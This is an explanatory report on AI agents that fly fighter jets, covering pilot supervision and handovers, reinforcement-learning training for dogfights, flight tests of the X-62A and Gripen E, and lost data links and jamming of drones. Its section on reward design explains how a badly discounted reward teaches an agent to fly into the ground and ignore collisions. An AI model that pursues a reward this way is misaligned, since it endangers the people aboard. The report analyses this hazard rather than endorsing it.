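Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said in October 2026 that the agents were ready for operational use and that the Swedish air force might need "months, or single digits of years" to absorb them. Separating the software makes this speed possible and protects the aircraft if an agent crashes or freezes. But an agent that is working properly can still choose a bad manoeuvre, which must then be stopped by an automatic limit or a pilot who notices in time.

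### Watching an agent fly

A safety pilot on a test flight can give the agent full attention. In combat, the pilot would be managing weapons, sensors and perhaps other aircraft while the agent flew. As the agent became more reliable, the pilot would also have less reason to check on it.

*Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024) measured this effect in a flight simulator, where people who were not pilots worked with an automated pilot on a surveillance mission over the sea. One version followed a route, and participants had to intervene to keep it away from enemy ships. Another version avoided the ships by itself. The aircraft suffered less damage with the second version, but only 44.4% of participants passed a question about the situation around them, compared with 70.3% with the first. The better automation made the flight safer but left people less prepared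 to take over. Trained fighter pilots might do better, but they would also have much less time.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes a live-flight study in which nine evaluation pilots flew nine combat scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission-management task while an autonomous agent flew the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their gaze between the agent and the task, and their mental workload.

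Smith and Schnell (2026) then tested a system designed to improve how pilots divide their attention, in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study that ACE partly funded. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it on, they performed better, trusted the agent more and had a lower mental workload.

The agents' control of the aircraft in Smith and Schnell's experiment was simulated. *Automating Flight Control* describes how, at Schnell's laboratory at the University of Iowa, the AI generated commands and a safety pilot in an L-29 jet trainer carried them out. This is a sensible way to study attention without giving an unproven agent control of the aircraft. However, the pilot being studied may have watched the agent less anxiously because a second human was on board to prevent a crash.

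Neither experiment's listed measures include takeover time, the seconds a person needs to resume control. For a fighter, this is perhaps the most important number. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. If its pilot needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and take the stick, the jet falls 375 metres before the recovery starts. Pulling out at 5 g then takes roughly another 210 metres, less than the height lost during the pilot's delay.

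A pilot who takes over quickly may still do it badly. A pilot who has been studying a radar display may not know which way the agent was rolling the aircraft, or why. If the agent was turning hard to avoid a missile that the pilot hasn't noticed, levelling the wings would be dangerous.

### Knowing who is flying

Mode confusion happens when a pilot is mistaken about what the automation is doing or whether it is in control. The best-known examples come from airliners. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent.

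When an aircraft has several possible controllers, the pilot may be wrong about which one is flying. If the pilot thinks the agent is flying but it has disengaged, nobody is flying. If the pilot thinks the agent is off but it is on, the two may work against each other, or the pilot may move the stick and get no response.

A pilot can see the position of a physical switch, but that position may not show who is in control. If the agent disengages automatically, the switch will still point to "AI" unless designers make it spring back. Hobbs and colleagues therefore have the aircraft report the actual state of the control selector to the crew, along with whether the runtime assurance program is active, intervening, off or faulty. This gives the crew the right information, but a pilot in a dogfight still has to find time to read it.

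### Too much trust and too little

A pilot who trusts an agent too much stops watching it, while one who trusts it too little keeps interrupting it or checks it so often that it saves the pilot no effort. ACE's researchers wanted to measure trust during flight, when a questionnaire would be useless.

Self-driving car developers summarise their progress as miles per disengagement, the distance a car covers before a person takes over, according to a briefing published by the FAA (2022). *Automating Flight Control* reports that DARPA considered the same measure for ACE. The measure is hard to interpret because a pilot may disengage when the agent makes a mistake or when the pilot wrongly expects one. The score also improves if the pilot has stopped paying attention and misses errors that should have prompted a takeover.

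A count of disengagements therefore has to be compared with how well the agent was flying. Slides from the NDIA, an American defence industry association, describe this comparison for dogfights. Sensors and the pilot's behaviour provide an estimate of the pilot's trust, and the agent's past performance in similar situations provides an estimate of how much trust it deserves. SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's work on trust, had measured and modelled pilots' trust but had not yet assessed it against the agents' abilities, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. Highland and colleagues also could not yet say whether the trust they measured was too high, too low or about right.

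Pilots' trust can also be slow to fall when an aircraft is unreliable. In a simulator study reported by PsyPost, experienced fighter pilots supervised four uncrewed jets at a time, and having an unreliable jet among them did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. The pilots may have been right to judge each aircraft separately, but jets in a real formation could well run the same software and share the same fault.

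### Voluntary and forced handovers

How a handover starts also affects what the pilot understands afterwards. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this on 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. In a simple desktop simulation, each aviator did four jobs at once: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from the tasks they faced. When the estimate was too high, the automation either offered to take over one of the jobs or took it over automatically.

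Aviators understood the situation much better when the handover was voluntary. The effect size was 0.58, on a scale from 0 (the type of handover made no difference) to 1 (it explained all the variation in the scores). They also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking on it. Displays that explained what the automation was doing and why increased the aviators' workload. The best combination was a voluntary handover with a sparse display.

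The simulation was far simpler than a cockpit, and the automation took over single tasks rather than a whole aircraft. The result still supports the method used in VENOM, where the pilot flips the switch, but it gives no reason to rule out forced handovers in an emergency. All 24 aviators in the experiment were awake, whereas an unconscious pilot has no understanding of the situation to preserve. Vogl and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued that forced handovers can be a vital safety net when a person is incapacitated or slow to respond.

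### When nobody can agree to the handover

In a voluntary handover, the pilot chooses when the agent takes over, sees whether it behaves properly and can take the aircraft back a second later. If the pilot of a single-seat aircraft is incapacitated, nobody on board can confirm that the software should take over or reverse the decision if it was a mistake.

The X-62A's logic would make matters worse in this case. Hobbs and colleagues list loss of consciousness under high g among the events that could lead to an accident, but all three of their early routes out of AI control return control to the safety pilot. If that pilot has passed out, a safety trip transfers the aircraft from software that can fly it to an unconscious person. The second person aboard might be able to help, but a solo VENOM pilot has no such backup. An aircraft meant to survive its pilot's incapacitation needs another fallback,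 such as a simpler program that can hold it level and fly it home.

The two possible errors also have unequal consequences. If the software takes over from a healthy pilot, the pilot can switch it off, although losing control for even a few seconds in a dogfight could be fatal. If the software fails to take over from an unconscious pilot, no one can correct it. This is a reason to make the software quick to take over and to give the pilot a switch that can always cancel the takeover. However, a half-conscious pilot may operate the switch without having decided to.

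Someone outside the aircraft could supply the missing confirmation. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a Canadian two-seat light aeroplane in which either a safety pilot aboard or a pilot at a ground station could take over from the automation. In a fighter formation, the other pilots are closer than a ground station. Writing for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Ichaso asked whether the AI or any pilot still awake should take control of a formation in which some pilots are unconscious. Help from the ground or from another pilot in the formation requires a working radio link and someone with time to assess another aircraft's emergency.

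The software could also ask the pilot directly and treat silence as consent. For example, it might warn that it will take control in five seconds unless the pilot responds. At 10,000 metres, the jet in the 30-degree dive would lose 625 metres during the countdown and still have plenty of height to recover. At 500 metres, it would hit the ground one second before the countdown ended.

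## How AI agents learn to fly fighters, and what flight tests have shown

Whether software should take over an aircraft without the pilot's approval depends partly on how well it flies. An AI agent learns to fly by practising, so engineers have to examine what it practised and then watch it fly.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe that practice in unusual detail in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They built an agent called PHANG-MAN at Lockheed Martin for the trials, a simulated dogfighting competition that DARPA held as a forerunner to its ACE flights.

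### State, actions and reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a state (a set of numbers describing the situation), chooses an action and gets a reward. Fifty times per simulated second, PHANG-MAN received the position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust of its own F-16, and the position, speed and attitude of its opponent. It then set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, which a pilot would control with the stick, pedals and throttle lever. Its policy, the mapping from states to actions, was a neural network.

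The competition's own reward was damage. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the agent's nose:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

That gives 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after five minutes was a draw.

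An agent can hardly learn from rewards for damage alone. If its nose points in a random direction, the opponent falls inside a two-degree cone around the nose about once in 13,000 tries. An untrained agent almost never does damage, so it can't tell a bad turn from a worse one. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes as supplemental rewards that make a problem easier to learn. Lockheed's engineers penalized the agent for the angle between its nose and the opponent, and one version rewarded it for closing in from behind. Fighter pilots helped the engineers define a good position.

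Training then looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Lockheed's training method also gave a bonus for varied actions, so that the agent kept exploring after finding something that worked.

### A reward that teaches an agent to crash

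Suppose an agent is chasing an opponent in a steep dive and will hit the ground in five seconds unless it starts pulling up now. Under an invented scoring rule, it earns 5 points for each second it has the opponent in its sights and loses half a point for each second it doesn't.

If the agent follows the opponent down, it scores 25 points before the crash ends the fight. If it pulls up, it loses 10 points during the 20 seconds it takes to get back into position. It then has an even chance of another five seconds in a firing position, for an average gain of 12.5 points. Pulling up therefore earns only 2.5 points on average, so the agent learns to fly into the ground.

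Deducting 100 points for a crash would fix this if future rewards and penalties counted in full, but PHANG-MAN's flying policies used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at 50 steps a second. A reward therefore counted for 60% of its value if it was one second away, 8% at five seconds and less than 1% at ten. The 100-point penalty for a crash five seconds away shrinks to about 8 points, while the reward for staying on target is still worth about 9.

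| Scoring rule | Follow the opponent down | Pull up |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a crash | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 points off for a crash | −75 | 2.5 |
| The same penalty, with PHANG-MAN's discount | about 1 | about −1 |

Lockheed's engineers avoided this trap by charging for low flying before the aircraft reached the floor. At each step the penalty was

4 / (1 + e^((height in feet − 1,300)/20))

This penalty is close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. The policy called the conservative shooter earned about 3 points per step for a good firing position, so it lost points overall when it shot from below 1,200 feet. The version Lockheed entered in the final event never hit the floor in 300 evaluation fights and won 191 of them. Another version, whose top layer was rewarded only for gun positions, hit the floor three times and won 150 fights, but the two versions also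 differed in other ways.

Pope and colleagues report that the shooting policies learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Their reward depended on pointing at the opponent but not on the direction of approach. Two fighters closing head on at 1,200 miles per hour cross the whole firing zone in 1.4 seconds, then have less than a third of a second before they meet. The shooting policies' scoring formula did not penalize collisions, so it gave them no incentive to avoid them. Only the third policy, which tried to get behind the opponent, lost points for coming too close.

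### Opponents and specialists

An agent also needs opponents to train against. PHANG-MAN started with easy, scripted ones. Once it was winning more often than it lost, Lockheed added earlier versions of PHANG-MAN and imitations of rival teams' agents, 30 opponents in all. It also fought copies of itself, a method known as self-play. The training program arranged more fights against the opponents PHANG-MAN had trouble beating.

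In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does. However, the two copies can settle into habits that work only against each other. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore adds a stage called league play after self-play. In each league fight, the agent faces an opponent drawn at random from several trained policies with different aims, such as attacking or evading.

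Lockheed split PHANG-MAN into three specialist policies. The "control zone" policy maneuvered to get behind the opponent and stay there. The aggressive shooter took the most damaging shots even if they left it exposed, and the conservative shooter favored holding a scoring position. Ten times a second, a fourth policy called the selector chose which of the three would fly. The engineers trained the specialists first, for up to a month each, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week.

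This arrangement is called a hierarchy. In 100 fights against the conservative shooter flying alone, the finished agent won 62 and lost 26. Against the aggressive shooter, it won 65 and lost 16. A hierarchy also lets engineers add a specialist to correct a weakness without retraining the rest. In principle, one specialist could protect the pilot's body, but none of PHANG-MAN's rewards included load factor.

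### Why a winner in simulation can fail in a jet

AI agents train in simulators because they need far more practice than any air force could fly. Data from real aircraft are also scarce, expensive and often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). Agents trained this way learn how the simulator behaves, including its errors.

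If a jet responds a tenth of a second later than the simulator did, an agent rolling it at 180 degrees per second will overshoot the intended bank angle by 18 degrees. The agent then corrects and may overshoot the other way.

*BVR Sim* (2026) reports 960 simulated fights for each combination of agent and aircraft, against an opponent that followed fixed rules. An agent trained only in an F-16 won 80% of its fights in an F-22 when the controller between the agent and the aircraft had settings for the F-22, but none when the controller had the F-16's settings. In an F/A-18, the agent won 22% with the F/A-18's settings and 2% with the F-16's. The agent's tactics were the same each time, but with the F-16's settings, the other aircraft did not respond to its commands as the F-16 had in training.

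The computer an agent runs on can also affect its results. Lockheed's team found that identical networks given the same inputs produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences built up until some wins became losses. The engineers suspected rounding and fixed the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Testing an agent only on the machine that trained it would not reveal this kind of fault.

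Engineers have two main ways of narrowing the gap between the simulator and the real aircraft. They can vary the simulator on purpose, changing the aircraft's weight or adding noise to its sensors, so that the agent can't rely on exact values. They can also correct the simulator with flight data. Suppose it predicts that a jet needs half a second to roll through 90 degrees, but recordings from a flight show 0.6 seconds. Engineers feed the recorded commands into the simulator, adjust its model until the simulated roll matches the real one, and retrain the agent. The correction covers only what the jet did on that flight, so a simulator tuned on gentle turns may still mispredict violent ones.

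### AlphaDogfight, 2020

Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials. PHANG-MAN finished second to an agent from the company Heron Systems. It also won all five rounds against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

If the two had been equally good, the agent would have won five in a row about 3% of the time, so it was very probably better at this game. But the simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, which a real jet doesn't have. It had this data even when the opponent was behind it, where a pilot has to twist round to look. The agent also had no body to protect and couldn't hurt anyone in a collision. The result shows that reinforcement learning can produce excellent manoeuvring when the situation is fully known.

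### The X-62A dogfights, 2022 and 2023

Machine-learning agents first controlled the flight path of a real fighter in December 2022, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The aircraft, the X-62A, made 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. In some, agents from DARPA's ACE programme dogfought simulated opponents. In others, agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, according to The Aviationist. Because the opponents were simulated, the flights tested whether the agents could handle the real aircraft without the risk of a collision, the most dangerous part of a dogfight.

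A crewed F-16 took over as the opponent in September 2023. The test team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones and finished with the jets flying nose to nose. They came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. Over 21 flights from December to September, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Because the agent changed during that period, the flights can't be treated as repeated trials of a single design.

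DARPA published no score. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, told reporters that the purpose was to show that people can test such agents safely, according to Defense One. The tests achieved that, but they are weaker evidence of fighting skill, partly because the agent did not rely on sensors to track its opponent. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent received the opponent's data directly, in fewer than 100 numbers, whereas sensors can produce megabits every second. The aircraft also faced no jamming and no uncooperative opponent.

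ACE's flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. That May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while the AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride shows how much the Air Force trusted its test arrangements, but a single flight adds almost no evidence about the agent.

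### A drone dogfight in China

Researchers at an aerodynamics research centre in Sichuan, China, have reported a real dogfight between two small drones, one controlled by onboard AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds, according to a March 2023 South China Morning Post article about their paper.

This test removed the safety pilot, which no crewed test has done, but only because a crash would have cost little. The human was also at a disadvantage, with no feel for the aircraft's motion, a narrower view than from a cockpit and a radio link that delayed every command. Small drones are slower and lighter than fighters and respond differently, so a policy that wins in one might be useless in the other, as the F-22 figures suggest. The report is credible evidence that Chinese researchers could move an agent from simulation into the air by 2023, but it provides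 little evidence of how well a Chinese agent would fly a fighter.

### The Gripen E trials, 2025

Saab and Helsing began with combat beyond visual range, where the agent has to manage distance, speed and angle against an opponent tens of kilometres away. The pilot of a Gripen E handed control to Helsing's agent, Centaur, on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, none of which involved firing a missile. Donald (2025), in *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials*, explains that the agent carried out the manoeuvres and then cued the pilot when weapons would be fired.

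For the third flight, the opponent was a real, crewed Gripen D, and the Gripen E tracked it with real sensors. The testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle. An airborne radar aircraft supported each side, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), and in some runs the testers cut off the command-and-control data to test how Centaur performed without it. This setup addresses part of the objection to the X-62A dogfights, because Centaur had to work from measurements that could be late or wrong.

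Saab's Peter Nilsson (2025) said in a conference presentation, *AI on wings*, that the project started on 1 January and reached its first flight in under five months. Each week Helsing trained a new version of Centaur for three or four days, which gave it about 30 years of simulated experience, and Saab then tested it in a Gripen simulator. The fights were one-on-one and took place in an area fixed in advance.

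Nilsson's slide gives the result as "50/50…in May". This is one of the few published scores against a human crew in the air, and it is much less one-sided than AlphaDogfight's 5–0. It is also imprecise, because the slide doesn't give the number of fights. If there were ten and each side won five, Centaur's true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Nilsson suggested the agent had improved since then, after "150 years of more training". Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said some pilots would still have a chance "but that will change fast".

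That may well be true of combat in which both sides know the rules, the area and the number of aircraft. But more years in a simulator won't help if a real enemy does something the simulator doesn't include.

### Evading missiles

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin revealed a project called Have Remy, in which its own AI controlled the X-62A for the first time. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School chose missile evasion as the task. The agent practised in billions of simulated missions, and the students then flew it through more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

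The missile was simulated, as Everstine notes in *Skunk Works Tests Missile-Evading AI On X-62A*. The same manoeuvre may fail against a real missile if it turns harder than the simulated one or has a seeker that is harder to fool. In its account, Lockheed also does not say how often the agent escaped.

The project is stronger evidence about the transfer from simulator to aircraft. Engineers recreated the agent's flight behaviour in the simulator, found the faults, and sent a corrected version back to the jet within hours. The students also assessed software that checks whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. This could be valuable because a growing difference between the two would be an early sign that the agent is in a situation it did not encounter in training. According to The Aviationist, it is unclear whether the team repeated the cycle of training and flying many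 times or completed it only once.

### HAVE HEAT and a live sensor

In April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A's next AI agent relied on a sensor aboard the jet to find its target: a Legion Pod, which detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a live T-38 training jet and sent the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. The agent did this 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

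Infrared sensors measure direction well but, unlike radar, do not measure distance directly. Search notes that they can also lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. An agent that had practised only with perfect data might turn the wrong way when the track jumped or vanished. HAVE HEAT therefore tested this problem, which the 2023 dogfights had left out. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's Kohler says the next step is to fit new radar, computers and data links, which should let an agent compare radar and infrared data.

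The figure of 27 counts intercepts and does not give a success rate. Even if the agent succeeded in all 27, its true failure rate could still be about one in ten. An intercept is also easier than a fight, because it ends when the aircraft reaches a good position, which is when an opponent would begin to resist. Two people were aboard for at least one of the flights, on 16 April, according to a photograph caption in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

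### Saab's own agents

Saab's own AI agents also controlled the Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range, in flights that the company made public in November 2026, as Singsit (2026) reported in *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Other trials covered tasks such as assessing an area, denying it to an enemy and judging the damage after an attack, according to Aviation International News. In future the agents could advise pilots or control uncrewed aircraft that fly with them, as Sällström (2026) explains in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen*.

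Nilsson's statement that these agents are ready for operational use is the manufacturer's judgement of its own product. It is plausible for an agent that makes suggestions a pilot can ignore, but it would need much more evidence for an agent that flies with nobody able to stop it.

The company has also begun training on a new Swedish computing centre with 1,152 of Nvidia's latest processors. Saab says it can now run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time it used to take to run 1,200. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying. An agent can now meet events that were too rare to come up before, such as an engine failure in the middle of a turn, provided that someone has put them in the simulator. It will also become very good at exploiting any error in the simulator, so the flights that check the simulator become more important as the computers get faster.

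### An agent with nobody to stop it

In the tests with crewed jets, people set up each fight and were ready to stop it. An agent taking over from a pilot who had just passed out would not have that help. The aircraft might be upside down, damaged or short of fuel, in a situation that testers had not planned for.

Training can deal with some of this. Lockheed trained PHANG-MAN's control zone policy from random positions and attitudes, so an agent can learn to handle an odd starting point. The reward is a harder problem. An agent trained only to win hasn't learned to fly home or to avoid 9 g turns, which would delay an unconscious pilot's recovery. The discount factor for PHANG-MAN's flying policies gives almost no weight to a loss ten seconds away, and effectively none to an empty fuel tank half an hour away. Engineers would have to train the agent explicitly to protect the pilot and return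 home, or give those tasks to other software.

The tests are also far too few to establish how often an agent fails. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, a test team would need about 3,000 representative flights without a failure, all with the same version of the software. The published campaigns consist of a few dozen flights, and engineers kept changing the agent between flights. The safety pilots in the 2023 dogfights never had to switch the agent off, which is encouraging but does not establish a failure rate that low.

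An incapacitated pilot may not need a fighting agent for long, since a simple rule-based program can handle the flight home. A learned agent would be useful in the minute or so after the pilot is lost, if a missile is already on its way or an enemy is close behind, because an aircraft that just levels its wings at that moment is an easy target. Have Remy is the test closest to this need. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares its aim with that of Auto GCAS, the system that already pulls F-16s away from the ground when their pilots do not. An agent of this kind would evade the missile, keep the load factor as low as the threat allowed, and then hand control to the simpler program. The published accounts of the X-62A and Gripen flights describe agents handing control back to a pilot, but none describes an agent handing control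 to a simpler program.

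## Flight with nobody aboard: remote operators, onboard autonomy and lost data links

A fighter whose pilot has passed out is effectively a drone. Air forces have flown drones for decades, so they know a good deal about how much a person can do over a radio link and what an aircraft should do when the link fails.

### From stick to task

The most direct kind of remote control copies the cockpit on the ground. The operator watches video from a camera in the aircraft's nose and moves a stick and throttle. The ground station transmits the positions of these controls many times a second, and the aircraft's flight control computer treats them like inputs from a pilot on board. The operator can't look away for long, and the aircraft has to transmit video constantly, which an enemy may detect.

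With waypoints, the operator sends a list of positions, heights and speeds, and an autopilot flies the aircraft from one position to the next. The operator may have nothing to change for minutes at a time.

The operator can also send a task and leave the flying to the software. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics uses as a stand-in for a CCA. The pilot sent it both waypoints and whole tasks over a data link, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone in live manned-unmanned combat drill*. One task was a combat air patrol, in which an aircraft flies back and forth to guard an area of airspace.

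The figures in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| The operator sends | How often | Tolerable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick and throttle positions | Many times a second | A fraction of a second | Nobody is steering |
| Waypoints | Every few minutes | Several seconds | The autopilot flies on to the last point |
| A task | A few times a flight | Often a minute or more | The software can carry on with the task |

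"Push-button" flight is harder to classify. Before the YFQ-44A first flew, Anduril's Diem Salmon said that an operator would press a button and the jet would taxi, take off, fly its test plan and land, following a preset route and list of actions (Defense-Aerospace, *YFQ-44A Flight Imminent, Anduril Advances Early Autonomy for Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft*). The operator does very little on such a flight, but the software may not be deciding much either, because a fixed script would be enough to fly it.

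### Half a second

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres. A command from the operator has to go up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, which takes at least

2 × 35,786 / 299,792 = 0.24 seconds

where the second number is the speed of light in kilometres per second. The picture that prompted the command took just as long to reach the operator. Nearly half a second therefore passes between an event and the first effect of the operator's response, and a jet at 250 metres per second travels about 120 metres in that time. This leaves out the time the equipment needs to compress and encrypt the video and the time the operator needs to react, which together can push the total past one second.

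In a dogfight, that is far too long. An opponent in a level 9 g turn accelerates sideways at

9.81 × √(9² − 1) = 88 metres per second squared

and the distance it moves off its old line is half the acceleration times the square of the delay. That comes to about 10 metres after 0.48 seconds and 44 metres after a full second. A fighter is roughly 15 to 20 metres long, so an operator who aims a gun at the picture on the screen will miss. PHANG-MAN, the agent from the AlphaDogfight Trials, would have reset its controls 24 times during the signal's travel time alone.

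The delay also makes the operator's own aircraft harder to fly. If the wings rock from side to side about once a second and the operator pushes the stick against each roll, the correction arrives half a cycle late. By then the aircraft has already rolled the other way, so the correction makes the rocking worse. The operator has to make small inputs and wait to see their effect, whereas pilots in a dogfight make large inputs in quick succession.

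Distance isn't always the obstacle. Satellites in orbits about 550 kilometres up cut the minimum travel time to some 4 milliseconds each way, and a direct radio link over 100 kilometres takes a third of a millisecond. But a direct link needs a clear line between the antennas. Because the Earth curves, its range is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A ground station with a 10-metre mast can reach an aircraft at 10,000 metres from 425 kilometres away. If the aircraft descends to 100 metres, the range shrinks to 54 kilometres. Low satellites avoid that limit, and they weaken the argument from delay, though equipment and human reaction still cost time. The remaining case against remote dogfighting is that the operator has a poor view and depends on an unbroken link, close to an enemy who has every reason to break it.

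Delay matters little to an operator who is only supervising. If an order to turn for home arrives half a second late, the aircraft turns 120 metres further on, a negligible distance on a 200-kilometre flight. The US Air Force traditionally divided the work on its MQ-9 Reaper drones along these lines. A crew near the runway handled takeoff and landing over a direct link, and a crew in the United States flew the rest of the mission by satellite.

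### What the aircraft does when the link goes quiet

A lost link is the failure of the radio connection between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator. The aircraft can detect the failure only indirectly, when expected messages stop arriving.

The ground station usually sends a short message at regular intervals, even when the operator has no orders to give. Each valid message restarts a timer on the aircraft, and if the timer runs out, the software declares the link lost. The timer's length is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting real losses quickly. If the station sends one message a second and one in ten fails to arrive, five failures in a row occur about once every 31 hours of flying, and ten in a row about once every three million hours. Waiting ten seconds instead of five therefore nearly eliminates false alarms, but the aircraft flies another 1.25 kilometres unsupervised.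 Engineers can't rely on this arithmetic alone, because real failures tend to come in clumps, for instance when a banking aircraft puts its own wing between the antenna and the satellite.

The link can also fail in only one direction. If the aircraft still receives but no longer transmits, the operator can give orders but can't see their effects. In a careful design, the aircraft and the control station each report the last message they received from the other.

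During the wait, an aircraft flying to a waypoint can continue, but one that the operator was flying by stick needs an autopilot to take over almost at once, because holding the last stick position might roll it onto its back. Meanwhile the software tries other frequencies, antennas or satellites. In peacetime it can also set the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, to 7400, the code for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link.

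If the link doesn't return, the software follows a plan that people loaded beforehand. It usually has four options:

- It can continue the mission, which suits an aircraft with a task that needs no further decisions.
- It can circle at a chosen point where the link is likely to recover, as long as it has fuel.
- It can fly home or to another airfield along a stored route and land.
- It can end the flight by crashing in an empty area, if it can't reach a runway.

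The plan for a lost link often has the aircraft circle while it waits for the link to return, then fly home. If an aircraft has 1,200 kilograms of fuel, needs 500 to get home and keeps 200 in reserve, it has 500 left for circling. At 600 kilograms an hour, it can wait 50 minutes before it must leave.

Mission planners and the crew choose these points and times before take-off. They agree the route with whoever controls the airspace, and in war a commander decides how much risk the aircraft may take. The crew has to update the plan in flight, because a route home that was safe at take-off may later cross a storm or an enemy missile battery. Losing the link should not give the software any new authority to fire weapons.

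When the link comes back, the aircraft should discard any orders queued during the gap and let the operator take control deliberately. Otherwise it might suddenly carry out an order that made sense twenty minutes earlier but no longer does.

The plan for a lost link is also software, and it can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland and flew 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy said a software fault had stopped it from following its return procedure. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station. In September 2009, operators lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards the border with Tajikistan. An American F-15E shot it in the engine. The operators then regained contact and steered it into a mountain.

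### Jamming, false positions and stolen links

Jamming means transmitting noise that drowns out a signal. A jammer closer to the aircraft than the satellite has a large advantage, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. A satellite 36,000 kilometres away is 360 times as far from the aircraft as a jammer 100 kilometres away, so at equal transmitting power its signal arrives about 130,000 times weaker. Designers offset part of this disadvantage with antennas that pick up signals from the satellite's direction and reject those from below, and with radios that switch frequencies faster than the jammer can follow.

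To avoid jamming, both sides in the war in Ukraine now fly small attack drones that receive commands through a hair-thin optical fibre instead of by radio. The drones unreel the fibre behind them, often for more than ten kilometres. A jet can't trail a fibre across a country, so its designers have to make its data link harder to jam or make the aircraft less dependent on it.

Spoofing, the sending of false navigation signals, is harder to notice. Satellite navigation signals are very faint, so a stronger imitation can make a receiver report the wrong position. The autopilot then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas demonstrated this at White Sands in New Mexico by making a small hovering helicopter drone calculate that it was rising. The drone descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to stop it from hitting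 the ground.

An aircraft can check its position with an inertial navigation system, which adds up measured accelerations and needs no outside signal. A good one drifts by about one nautical mile an hour, or half a metre per second. If a false signal shifts the reported position sideways at 10 metres per second, the reported and inertial positions will be nearly six kilometres apart after ten minutes and the software should detect the difference, but a shift of half a metre per second looks like ordinary drift.

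Seizing a link is harder than blocking it, because the attacker has to send commands that the aircraft accepts. Military links guard against this with a secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from each message and its serial number. The aircraft rejects any message with the wrong code or an old number, so an attacker without the key cannot forge commands or replay recorded ones. These codes do not stop others from reading the link. In 2009 American officials confirmed that militants in Iraq had been able to watch unencrypted video from Predator drones using software that cost about $26. They found no sign that the militants had controlled an aircraft.

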